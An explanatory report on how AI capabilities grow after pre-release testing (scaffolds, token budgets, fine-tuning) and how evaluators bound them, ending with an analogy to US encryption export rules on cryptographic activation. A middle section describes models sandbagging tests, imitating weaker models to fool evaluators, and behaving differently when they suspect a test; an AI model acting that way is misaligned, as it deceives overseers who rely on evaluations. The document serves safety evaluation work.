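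A user with a fixed computing budget can use it for one long attempt or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with ten that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the average from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the budget. A longer attempt may still help even when a reviewer finds that extra attempts add little.

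### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a reading test are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which is the increase in training compute that would give the same improvement. If C is the computing used to train a model, and C′ is the computing needed to train one that matches the improved score without the enhancement, then

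CEG = C′ / C

In one experiment, a six-billion-parameter model wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a second trained model, a verifier, picked the best. Together they beat a 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution per problem. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing to train, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was more than 26.

Davidson and colleagues made estimates like this for techniques published up to 2023. Most had a CEG above five and many were above 20.

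| Technique | Estimated CEG | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| WebGPT: a web browser | More than 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Chain of thought: asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
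| LATS: a scaffold that searches over possible actions | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 |

These figures are best treated as rough historical estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Some of the large models in their comparisons had been trained inefficiently, which made the enhancements look better than they were. The estimate for chain of thought fell a lot when they used a different family of models. A CEG is also specific to one kind of task. A calculator may improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would, but not improve its translation at all. The measure doesn't work for tasks that no amount of training would let a model do without the tool, such as running a program.

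In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI used the same unit for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the gain at about ten times on mathematics and science questions, with a plausible range from one to 100. In one family of models, the extra training and the longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally. A user who can't retrain the model can get only the gain from longer thinking.

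### METR's 2024 experiment

METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, wanted to know how much safety margin an evaluator should leave for improvements made after a test. It assembled 195 fairly easy tasks in 12 groups, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers and questions that required web research. It then ran increasingly capable agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with up to 500,000 tokens per task.

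METR's GPT-4 series began with the raw pretrained model in a simple scaffold that could run code. METR then kept the scaffold and switched to the versions that OpenAI had trained further and released in March and June 2023. Next, it kept the June model and improved the scaffold, first with a better format for calling tools, then with tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the last version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them.

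| GPT-4 agent | Success rate, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Raw model, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 model, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| June 2023 model, best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's further training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR's work on the scaffold added eight points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. Two popular open-source scaffolds performed noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

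The first gain may be somewhat inflated, because METR spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the raw model. The second seems too small, because METR tried a limited set of techniques and its tasks did not let an agent submit several answers and learn which was right. The agents' scores had also levelled off by 500,000 tokens, whereas many newer models' scores keep rising past that point.

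### Changing the scaffold on newer models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled comparison of five models in three scaffolds, using questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The largest gap was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where the best scaffold scored 28 points above the worst. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault at the model's provider. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was six points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. Some of the difference between scaffolds may come from tools, because the simplest scaffold had a different set from the other two.

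METR found almost no difference in time horizon between its own scaffolds and commercial products for programmers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines time horizon by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and METR's ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in Codex and METR's Triframe scaffold. When METR resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. METR noted that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, whereas its tests ran without human help.

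Other comparisons fall between these two. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, found that the share of programming tasks solved differed by at most eight percentage points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

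These results are easier to reconcile if a scaffold mainly keeps the model's ability from being wasted. A poor scaffold can lower a model's score by many points, and replacing it will look like a large gain. Once the model has suitable tools and a sensible loop, further work on the scaffold may mostly reduce the cost of each success. Lower costs still matter for safety, because an attacker whose costs fall a hundredfold can afford a hundred times as many attempts. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on a public leaderboard and found roughly hundredfold cost differences in the most extreme cases. Many of the best scaffolds in their data were built for the particular benchmark, so they might do less well elsewhere.

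### Larger budgets as an unlock

The gains from computing time are clearest in security, where a model can usually test whether an attack has worked. AISI tested models on short security tasks and estimated the length of task they could complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, with the same weights, increased the estimate from about 40 minutes to about four hours for one recent model, and from about two hours to about 14 for the most capable models.

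A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates an attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A reviewer who stops every run at two million tokens would record a failure both for a model that could never finish the attack and for one that needed a few more hours.

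AISI reports that runs at its 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If a model succeeded on 5% of such runs, an attacker who could reliably tell which runs succeeded would spend about $200 per success. Evaluators spend more because they have to run many tasks several times each. As token prices fall, the same money buys more tokens, so people may be able to do more with a model after its release even if nobody improves the model or its scaffold.

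Extra computing time does much less on some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that evaluators typically use with much larger ones.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
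| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software result probably reflects a typical budget that was already large. HealthBench is different because the models had no tools, and thinking longer could not give them medical facts they lacked.

Within security, the effect may also differ between attack and defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with spending, but the highest score on a test of investigating past attacks came from a fairly cheap run. This may be because a defender needs the right evidence, and more reasoning can't replace a record the agent never looked up.

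### The case that model-level review is weakening

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that gains like these undermine a system of AI governance that relies on testing models before release. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, use the term non-model gains for improvements that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training. They distinguish three kinds:

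- Inference gain comes from more computing time when the model runs.
- Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate instructions or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose.
- Asset gain comes from something restricted that the developer and testers did not have, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware.

An inference gain mostly unlocks latent capability, an asset gain adds capability, and a systems gain can do either or both. Goemans and colleagues expect other sources of gains to matter later, including robot bodies, models that learn while in use, and interactions among large numbers of deployed systems.

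The paper's main example of a systems gain is Big Sleep, which Google built by giving a language model a debugger, a code browser and other tools. It was the first such agent to find a zero-day, a software fault unknown to the software's maker. The paper also cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in 2025. Big Sleep shows what a scaffold can add, but it is weak evidence on whether outsiders will surprise a developer, because Google also develops the underlying models. The Chinese group's scaffold is better evidence on that question.

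As an example of inference gain, they cite DeepSeek-V3.2. This open-weight model beat Gemini 3, which they consider generally stronger, on several well-known benchmarks while using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An attacker might therefore narrow the gap between open and closed models by running an open one for longer. But the comparison is between two different models, so it cannot show how much of the result came from the extra tokens. AISI's tests of one model at several budgets are stronger evidence for the effect.

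The evidence on asset gain is thin, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge. To show that the gain could be large, they cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. The estimates of that size for specialised data came from fine-tuning a model on cleaned scientific papers, which were not secret, and testing it on mathematics. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.

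Goemans and colleagues conclude from these cases that developers will find it harder to discover all their models' capabilities before release. Scaffolds cost little compared with pre-training, and a successful design can spread freely. The researchers want to keep testing models while adding oversight of the systems built on them, the organisations that supply those systems, AI agents and cloud computing. They also want preparations for harm that these measures fail to prevent.

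### Does the base model still set the limit?

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that gains made outside the model matter little because a scaffold can't take a weak model far. Big Sleep and other well-known agents all used models at or near the frontier. If the base model sets the limit, reviewing base models is still the best way to control the risk.

Some of the measurements support this. In METR's 2024 experiment, moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 raised performance far more than improving the scaffold did. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving before it reached the 100 million tokens they allowed, apparently because the attack was too difficult for it.

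Goemans and colleagues reply that danger depends on how many people can reach a harmful capability as well as on what the best model can do. As ordinary models improve, more people can reach a given level of capability by adding tools or computing time, even if only frontier models can exceed it. They accept that the base model still matters and argue only that reviewing it will achieve less than it used to.

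The reply is persuasive about access, but the objection is a weak defence of current reviews for a more basic reason. Even if the weights limit what a model can do, a test with a small budget does not measure that limit. AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra computing time than older ones, so better weights can widen the gap between a model's low-budget score and what it can do. This is a reason to keep reviewing models, but with more demanding tests.

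### Which gains an evaluator can forecast

Goemans and colleagues think inference gains are the easiest to forecast because they often follow a regular curve. In AISI's security tests, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that rate held, the model would succeed about 41% of the time with 200 million tokens.

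Scores can't exceed 100%, so the line must eventually level off, and it may do so much earlier. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reported no plateau in seven models released up to February 2026, but McFadyen and colleagues later found that the newer Mythos Preview levelled off at a high score on one of the same simulated attacks. AISI still regards predicting the results of high-budget runs from low-budget ones as an open problem. Such forecasts are most useful when the model, scaffold and type of task stay the same and the budget is not far beyond the largest one tested.

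Systems gains are harder to forecast. An evaluator can measure how much today's scaffolds add, but a new scaffold may work differently, and gains do not carry over reliably from one model to another. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one on GAIA helped some models and hurt others, while a different specialised scaffold helped consistently on a benchmark of scientific programming. An evaluator could use the average of past gains to estimate a rough safety margin, but not to predict which model would respond unusually well to a future scaffold.

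Goemans and colleagues doubt that forecasting asset gains is practical, because even their current size is hard to establish. A developer can't test its model with classified data it isn't allowed to see. Someone who holds the data could run that test, but might learn little about what the model would do with other classified data.

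## How hard an evaluator must try before calling a capability absent

An evaluator can't forecast every later gain in capability but still has to decide at review what a failed test means. The test shows only that the system failed in one configuration, so the evaluator needs a further argument before drawing conclusions about untested ones.

### Lower and upper bounds

When a model completes a task, its success sets a lower bound on its capability, provided it hadn't memorised the answer. To establish an upper bound, an evaluator would have to show that no prompt, tool, budget or round of fine-tuning could get more out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds but not upper ones, and that current methods cannot overcome this limitation. Even with the same configuration,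 a user who makes many more attempts may succeed where the evaluator saw only failures.

A failed test starts to support an upper bound on a capability when the evaluators can argue that they tried at least as hard, and as skilfully, as anyone whose success would matter. Readers can't judge that argument unless they know what the evaluators did. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that developers publish each result as a lower bound, with the conditions under which they obtained it.

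Finding the most a model can do also requires a different kind of test from measuring its average performance. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), only the average requires large samples. Evaluators looking for the upper limit can let a person step in when an agent meets a refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server. These obstacles have little to do with the skill being tested, though the same help would bias a measurement of average performance.

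### Deciding which failures are real

METR (2024) published guidelines for working out how much a failure shows. The evaluators begin with practice tasks, on which they improve the model's tools, instructions and fine-tuning. They then run the model on separate test tasks, read the record of every run that fell short and sort the failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals and a bug that cuts off the instructions. The evaluators repair the fault and rerun the task, or simply count the run as a success.
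- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. The evaluators should have made an honest effort to cure such failures on the practice tasks, but they let the remaining ones stand.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on one task and may do harm on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but a model told to hurry may make more mistakes.

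METR also lists warning signs, such as a model often failing even the easy tasks, which probably means its setup is poor. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR suggested testing this declaration by asking a second team to beat the score, and by later comparing the predicted capability with what agents achieve.

Whether a fix is obvious depends on the evaluator, and a failure that seems real may have a well-known fix three months later. METR called its guidelines informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

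### The bounding adversary

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives a more explicit argument for an upper bound. It treats the evaluator as a stand-in for the people who might misuse the model. If the evaluator is at least as dangerous as any of them, it is a bounding adversary, and its failure is evidence that they would fail too.

Redwood Research gives the example of a red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) with 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might use the model, and each member is probably more skilled. If the team can't get dangerous help from the model, a lone terrorist probably can't either. This comparison of labour and skill doesn't establish an upper limit on what the model could ever do.

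Comparing the red team with potential attackers is fairly simple while the deployment is stationary, meaning the model and its surroundings stay fixed. The comparison stops working when other people keep improving the methods for unlocking capabilities. No red team is more capable than the whole open-source community, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer could build a bounding adversary for the entire field of machine learning. But the red team, like a lone terrorist, can read whatever the community publishes. If it keeps repeating its tests with the latest public methods, it should stay ahead of the terrorist, even though it is far behind the community.

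Between tests, though, the number of people experimenting with a model matters. Suppose each person has one chance in 10,000 of finding a trick that unlocks a dangerous skill. A red team of 100 has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a community of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Once somebody publishes the trick, a lone terrorist only needs to copy it, and the red team's earlier failure is no longer good evidence that the skill is absent.

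Redwood Research proposes that developers forecast such improvements and test again as methods advance. This works best when the weights are secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can then act on a bad result.

### What a particular attacker could obtain

Redwood Research's argument only needs to cover people who might plausibly use the model for harm. An absolute ceiling on the model's capabilities would also have to cover a government with unlimited time. Most reviews only need to estimate what someone with a given amount of skill, money and time could get from the model.

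*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing the threat actor before designing the test. The description has six attributes, each with four or five levels.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts in existing products | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Knowledge of the dangerous subject | None | Intuitive mastery |
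| Organisation | One person or a very small cluster | An institution with 100 or more members |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory, and has several months but less than $1,000 to spend on a plot. This person already has most of the relevant knowledge, so a biology quiz would be a poor test of what the model adds. Zhang suggests measuring whether the model helps with planning, and using participants with expertise. Another example is a group of five criminals with more money, better AI skills, less knowledge of their target and only a few days. For them, the evaluator should measure whether the model speeds up research on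 the target.

The attacker's profile also determines how much elicitation is enough. If the attacker can only write prompts, the evaluator might test ways of rephrasing a refused request. If the attacker can change the weights, the evaluator should fine-tune the model and build scaffolds. The number of attempts should also depend on the attacker's time and money. Zhang finds that company policies often use labels such as "well-resourced" without defining them, which makes it hard to tell whether a test was realistic.

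Past attacks give some guidance on budgets. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent about $69 million in today's money making the nerve agent. An evaluator who budgeted only for the typical plot would miss the group that came closest to having its own chemical weapons programme.

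In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with very little computing, just eight hours on one H100 (a chip commonly used for AI), and no help from a stronger model or outside data. The attacker could run an open-weight model more times or for longer, have it rewrite its own prompts after failures, fine-tune it on its own correct solutions, or let it redesign its scaffold. On puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students, success rose by more than 40% relative to the starting agent. Some of these methods need a target that the attacker can retry freely, which a live website may not allow.

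At $5 an hour, the computing would cost $40, which is in Zhang's lowest band for money, but fine-tuning the model takes someone at the fourth of Zhang's five levels of technical skill. An attacker profile with little money and little skill would therefore exclude this method, perhaps wrongly, because one expert can fine-tune an open-weight model and upload it for people without that skill to download. An evaluator who limits the attacker's own skill should also allow for what the attacker could copy from others.

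### A model that holds back

A skilled red team can still miss a capability if the model does worse in tests than it could. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shows mathematically why behaviour alone can't rule this out. The proof rests on an asymmetry that also holds for people. Someone with normal colour vision can sort red and green cards as a colour-blind person would, by ignoring the difference, but a colour-blind person can't sort them by colour because the cards look the same to them.

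Mahran represents the model and the evaluator by the inputs each can tell apart. A model that can draw every distinction the evaluator can, and perhaps finer ones, can act as though it draws none finer than the evaluator's. If it imitated a weaker model exactly, no evaluator could detect this from its answers. A pass therefore shows that the model can draw at least the distinctions tested, but a fail doesn't show that it can't unless the model is cooperating. Cooperation must be a premise of any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) that relies on behavioural tests alone to show that an ability is absent.

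The proof describes a worst case. Mahran lets the model use any strategy that its perception allows, even one a real model couldn't work out. A skill also requires more than telling inputs apart, since a person can see every card clearly and still play badly. And the evaluator can fine-tune the model, which may remove its tendency to hold back, as it often did with the password-locked models.

Redwood Research examines when training would remove a model's reluctance to show what it can do. General training to be helpful should remove a reluctance that affects many tasks, because it will come up often during training. A model that holds back only on a few strategically important tasks is harder to correct. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, fine-tunes on five and tests on the other five. If the model deliberately fails at just one task, and that task is in the test half, the fine-tuning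 does not address the failure. However, a model that is good at everything except one closely related skill looks suspicious.

Redwood Research thought that the models of the time were barely capable of the reasoning this would take, but that is less reassuring now. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, lists recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated in their written reasoning about being in a test. When Apollo edited such speculation out of the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 in an experiment, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The experiment measured how the model tended to behave, not what it was able to do, but it shows that a model's beliefs about being tested can greatly change a result.

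Reading a model's reasoning does not always reveal that it suspects a test. Anthropic examined the internal activations of Mythos Preview and found signs that it suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, although it wrote this down in only 0.8%. An evaluator who could see only the text would have missed most of these cases.

### Advantages over later users

A developer can make up for an evaluator's limited time by giving the evaluator access that ordinary users lack. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this access into three levels, each of which includes the one before. The levels are meant to match the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

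| Level | What the evaluator can do | Mistakes it reduces | Main costs and risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Use a version without refusals, switch off safeguard classifiers, read the written reasoning | Taking a refusal or a blocked answer for a lack of ability | Someone could misuse the version without refusals |
| AL2 | Fine-tune on any data, change how the model picks tokens, see the probability of each token | Missing latent capability, relying on noisy estimates | Token probabilities can reveal the model's design, and a leaked fine-tuning method could help attackers |
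| AL3 | See and change activations, see gradients (the signals that guide training), choose a new training objective | Missing behaviour that never shows in the answers | An outsider might reconstruct parts of the model, and the work takes longer |

Token probabilities greatly reduce the sampling an evaluator needs. If a model has to answer A, B, C or D, a single query can show that the model gives the right letter a probability of 30%. Without token probabilities, the evaluator would have to ask the question dozens of times to get a decent estimate.

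The levels also differ in how much information the developer gives the evaluator, though extra information is of little use without time to read it. At AL1 this information includes the standing instructions, the tools the model will have and the subjects its training data covered. At AL3 the evaluator also receives the full reports of the company's own tests, which may show whether a low score came from a weak model or from too little effort by the testers.

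Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators at least 20 business days for AL1 and AL2 and more for AL3. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests but rarely enough to build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer review takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also change the model during the review, so the evaluator tests a slightly different model from the one released.

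Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could already offer AL2 safely, for example by letting evaluators fine-tune a model through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. AL3 is more speculative, and as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model.

The advantage each level gives an evaluator depends on what access users will have. If a host does not sell fine-tuning, an evaluator who can fine-tune the model has a large advantage over every customer. With an open-weight model, even AL3 gives the evaluator only the same access as anyone who downloads the files, and those users have years to work on the model while the evaluator has weeks. Evaluators of open-weight models therefore have to rely more on skill and computing power, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker would.

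### Calculating a safety margin

However good the access, the evaluator will miss something, and methods will improve after the test. A safety margin allows for both. METR (2024) proposed one to cover improvements that the developer makes before its next evaluation, as well as those made by outsiders, particularly if they steal the weights. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

estimated capability = measured score + expected gain before the next review + allowance for uncertainty

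The developer compares the estimate with a threshold at which it would add safeguards or hold the model back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 42% of a set of dangerous security tasks, the threshold is 60%, and the next review is in six months. The evaluator expects new scaffolds to add three points. It also expects token prices to halve, so users could afford twice the computing time, which would add another five. It adds six more points to allow for chance and for skills that the test failed to bring out.

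| Invented example, in percentage points | Token prices halve | Token prices fall by three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 42 | 42 |
| Gain from new scaffolds | 3 | 3 |
| Gain from more computing time | 5 | 10 |
| Allowance for uncertainty | 6 | 6 |
| Estimated capability | 56 | 61 |
| Verdict at a threshold of 60 | Release | Hold back or add safeguards |

If prices halve one more time than forecast, the verdict reverses, even though the model and its test score are the same. The six-point allowance was for faults in the test, so the evaluator needs a separate allowance for errors in the forecast.

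Suppose the forecast could be wrong by five points. Adding this to the other six-point error gives a total of 61, so the model fails. If the two errors are independent, a statistician might combine them as √(6² + 5²), or about 7.8, which gives a total of 57.8, and the model passes. The larger total is probably safer here, because an evaluator who is bad at bringing out today's capabilities may well underestimate future ones too, and missed capabilities can only lower the score.

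The expected gain is the least reliable number in the sum. Eli and Joel warned in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* that their own attempt involved a lot of guesswork. Companies that use a margin seldom explain its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a developer that planned to test more often, or lower its alert threshold, if fast progress made its "safety buffer" too small. The assessors scored the developer 25% on explaining how it allowed for later improvements.

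Testing sooner reduces reliance on the forecast. If the gain builds up evenly, the 13 points in the second column become 6.5 after three months, and the total falls to 54.5. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it after a later review, so the margin has to cover the whole time people will use it. At the slower rate in the first column, the same model would reach the threshold after nine months.

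### The case against large margins

A large margin leads developers to restrict models for capabilities that may never appear. With a margin of 20 points, the developer in the example would hold back every model that scored above 40%, including many that no user would get above 50%. Users would lose the benefits of those models, such as help finding and repairing faults in their own software.

When Riegler and colleagues decided to publish most of their own software for testing attacks, they argued that limiting access would most hurt defenders and regulators with few resources, and would do least to stop well-funded attackers.

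Scores can also be too high before anyone adds a margin. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, and an automated judge rated 40% of them successful. A researcher who read those responses found no usable harmful instructions. The researcher worked alone and kept no record of each decision, but three other automated graders also gave much lower figures, between about 2% and 12%. These attacks tested the model's safeguards rather than its skills, but a lenient judge would also inflate scores on a capability test, and adding a margin would increase the error.

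Cautious assumptions also add up. An evaluator might use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, give it expert help, keep only the best of many attempts, count spurious failures as successes and then add 15 points to the score. Each step is defensible, but together they may overstate what any real attacker could do. Because no test can prove an upper bound on a model's capability, someone can always ask for a larger margin, and with a large enough margin, every useful model would fail.

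Riegler and colleagues nevertheless accept that the elicitation gap is the best argument for restricting access. They call limiting access "a rational hedge" when a developer can't tell how much others will get out of a model. This hedge is most useful for open weights, and less necessary for a host that tests often and can switch a function off. In both cases, the later checks that METR proposed would help set the margin, because a developer could compare its past forecasts with what users went on to achieve and see whether its margins had been too small or too large.

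## Encryption exports: functions that stay off until a key is issued

A firewall, a device that filters traffic going in and out of a network, needs no such margin if it ships with its encryption switched off, because its maker built the encryption and knows how strong it is and what turns it on. Export officials still have to decide whether to assess the firewall as shipped or as it will be with the encryption running. US officials now assess it as shipped, provided that only the maker can turn the encryption on, and they control exports of the key separately.

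### Licences and list entries

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular destination. Most ordinary goods don't need one. An American exporter checks by looking up the product on the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains. Each entry describes a kind of item and gives the reasons for controlling it. The exporter then checks those reasons against the destination on a separate chart to see whether the product needs a licence.

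The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, which defines terms for the export regulations, divides the list of controlled items into ten numbered categories, each with five lettered groups. In the entry 5A002, the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the A for equipment. The matching entries for software and technical know-how are 5D002 and 5E002.

These entries follow a list by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments (41 in 2017) that has coordinated controls on weapons and on civilian goods with military uses since 1996. The group's decisions take effect in the United States once the bureau writes them into its rules, usually some months later.

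Paragraph 5A002.a covers products that use strong encryption to keep data confidential. For ordinary encryption, in which both sides share one secret key, strong means a key of more than 56 bits. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. Among other things, the paragraph excludes encryption that only checks a user's identity or stops people copying films. It can also exclude products in which encryption is a side feature, such as a car with a built-in mobile phone, an official example quoted by Export Law Blog.

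### What counts as activation

A product with strong encryption falls outside 5A002.a if nobody can use the encryption, or if using it requires secure "cryptographic activation". The Bureau of Industry and Security defines cryptographic activation as any technique that specifically turns on an item's encryption "by means of a mechanism implemented by the manufacturer of the item". The mechanism must work for only a single instance of the item, or for only one customer, who may own several.

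The maker has to build the lock that keeps the encryption off. If a dealer buys ordinary firewalls, turns the encryption off in the settings menu and promises to keep it off, the firewalls still fall under 5A002.a, because the maker built nothing to stop someone from turning it on again.

When the mechanism is tied to a single instance, the key to one firewall can't unlock another. The official examples are licence keys based on serial numbers and digitally signed certificates. In a typical design, the maker combines the firewall's serial number with the name of the feature and signs the result with a secret code. The firewall holds a matching public code, which can check the signature but can't produce one. If a customer copies the key to a second firewall, the serial numbers don't match and the encryption stays off. A key can be tied to a single customer in much the same way, so a bank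 with 200 firewalls can unlock them all with one key, as long as that key doesn't work for anybody else.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page *Cryptographic Activation* makes clear that an insecure mechanism does not qualify for an exemption. If every unit accepts the same password and the manual lists it, the maker can refuse to sell someone the encryption but can't stop them from using it. The guidance gives no test of how secure a mechanism has to be, so some cases are open to argument. For example, a signature may be practically impossible to forge, but a skilled owner might still alter the firewall's software to skip the signature check.

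The table applies the guidance to five versions of the same firewall, assuming that no other exception covers it.

| State of the firewall's strong encryption | Does 5A002.a cover the firewall? |
|---|---|
| Running when it ships | Yes |
| Off, but the customer can turn it on in a menu | Yes |
| Off, and one published password turns it on in every unit | Yes |
| Off, and only a secure key from the maker, for this unit or customer, turns it on | No |
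| Off when it shipped, but the customer has since entered the maker's key | Yes |

A firewall outside 5A002.a may still need a licence because of some other entry or an embargo on the destination.

### The key as an export

A firewall shipped with its encryption turned off becomes a working encryption product when the buyer receives the key by email. If officials exempted the firewall and ignored the key, a maker could export strong encryption to anyone by sending the two separately. Paragraph 5A002.b addresses this by covering the means of activation, such as the key.

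The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2010 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2011) added this paragraph to the US list. The paragraph covered equipment designed or modified to bring an item up to a controlled level of encryption it would not otherwise reach, which included upgrades as well as simple on-switches. If a router shipped with weak encryption running and strong encryption locked, the router would be exempt, but the equipment that unlocked the strong encryption would be controlled. The same rule added matching paragraphs for software and know-how, so a maker couldn't avoid the control by emailing a program or a set of instructions.

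The control on the key is fairly light. Makers can often use a licence exception, which lets them export without an individual licence if they meet certain conditions. The main one for encryption is License Exception ENC, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception ENC 740.17(b)(3)* explains how it applies to activation mechanisms. The maker first submits a classification request, which asks the bureau to decide which entry covers the mechanism. It can then export the mechanism immediately to a list of favoured countries and after 30 days to most others, but not to embargoed destinations such as Cuba. Because the request concerns the mechanism and not each buyer, the maker does much of the customer screening.

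### How the rule developed

The US government's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) used the term "dormant cryptography" for built-in encryption that a product's designers had made inactive until the manufacturer enabled it, typically with parts or software that the customer bought separately. US export controls at the time applied both to products with dormant cryptography and to whatever enabled it.

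The Wassenaar Arrangement introduced the term "cryptographic activation" at its December 2010 meeting. The US rule that followed in May 2011 kept the control on the means of activation but exempted the locked product, in a new note to 5A002. The Bureau of Industry and Security described these changes as a clarification of existing policy and not a new control. The control was not new, since officials had controlled both the locked product and the means of activation in 2000. But the exemption is harder to describe as a clarification, because the 2000 guidance did not exempt locked products. The bureau may have relaxed its practice between 2000 and 2011.

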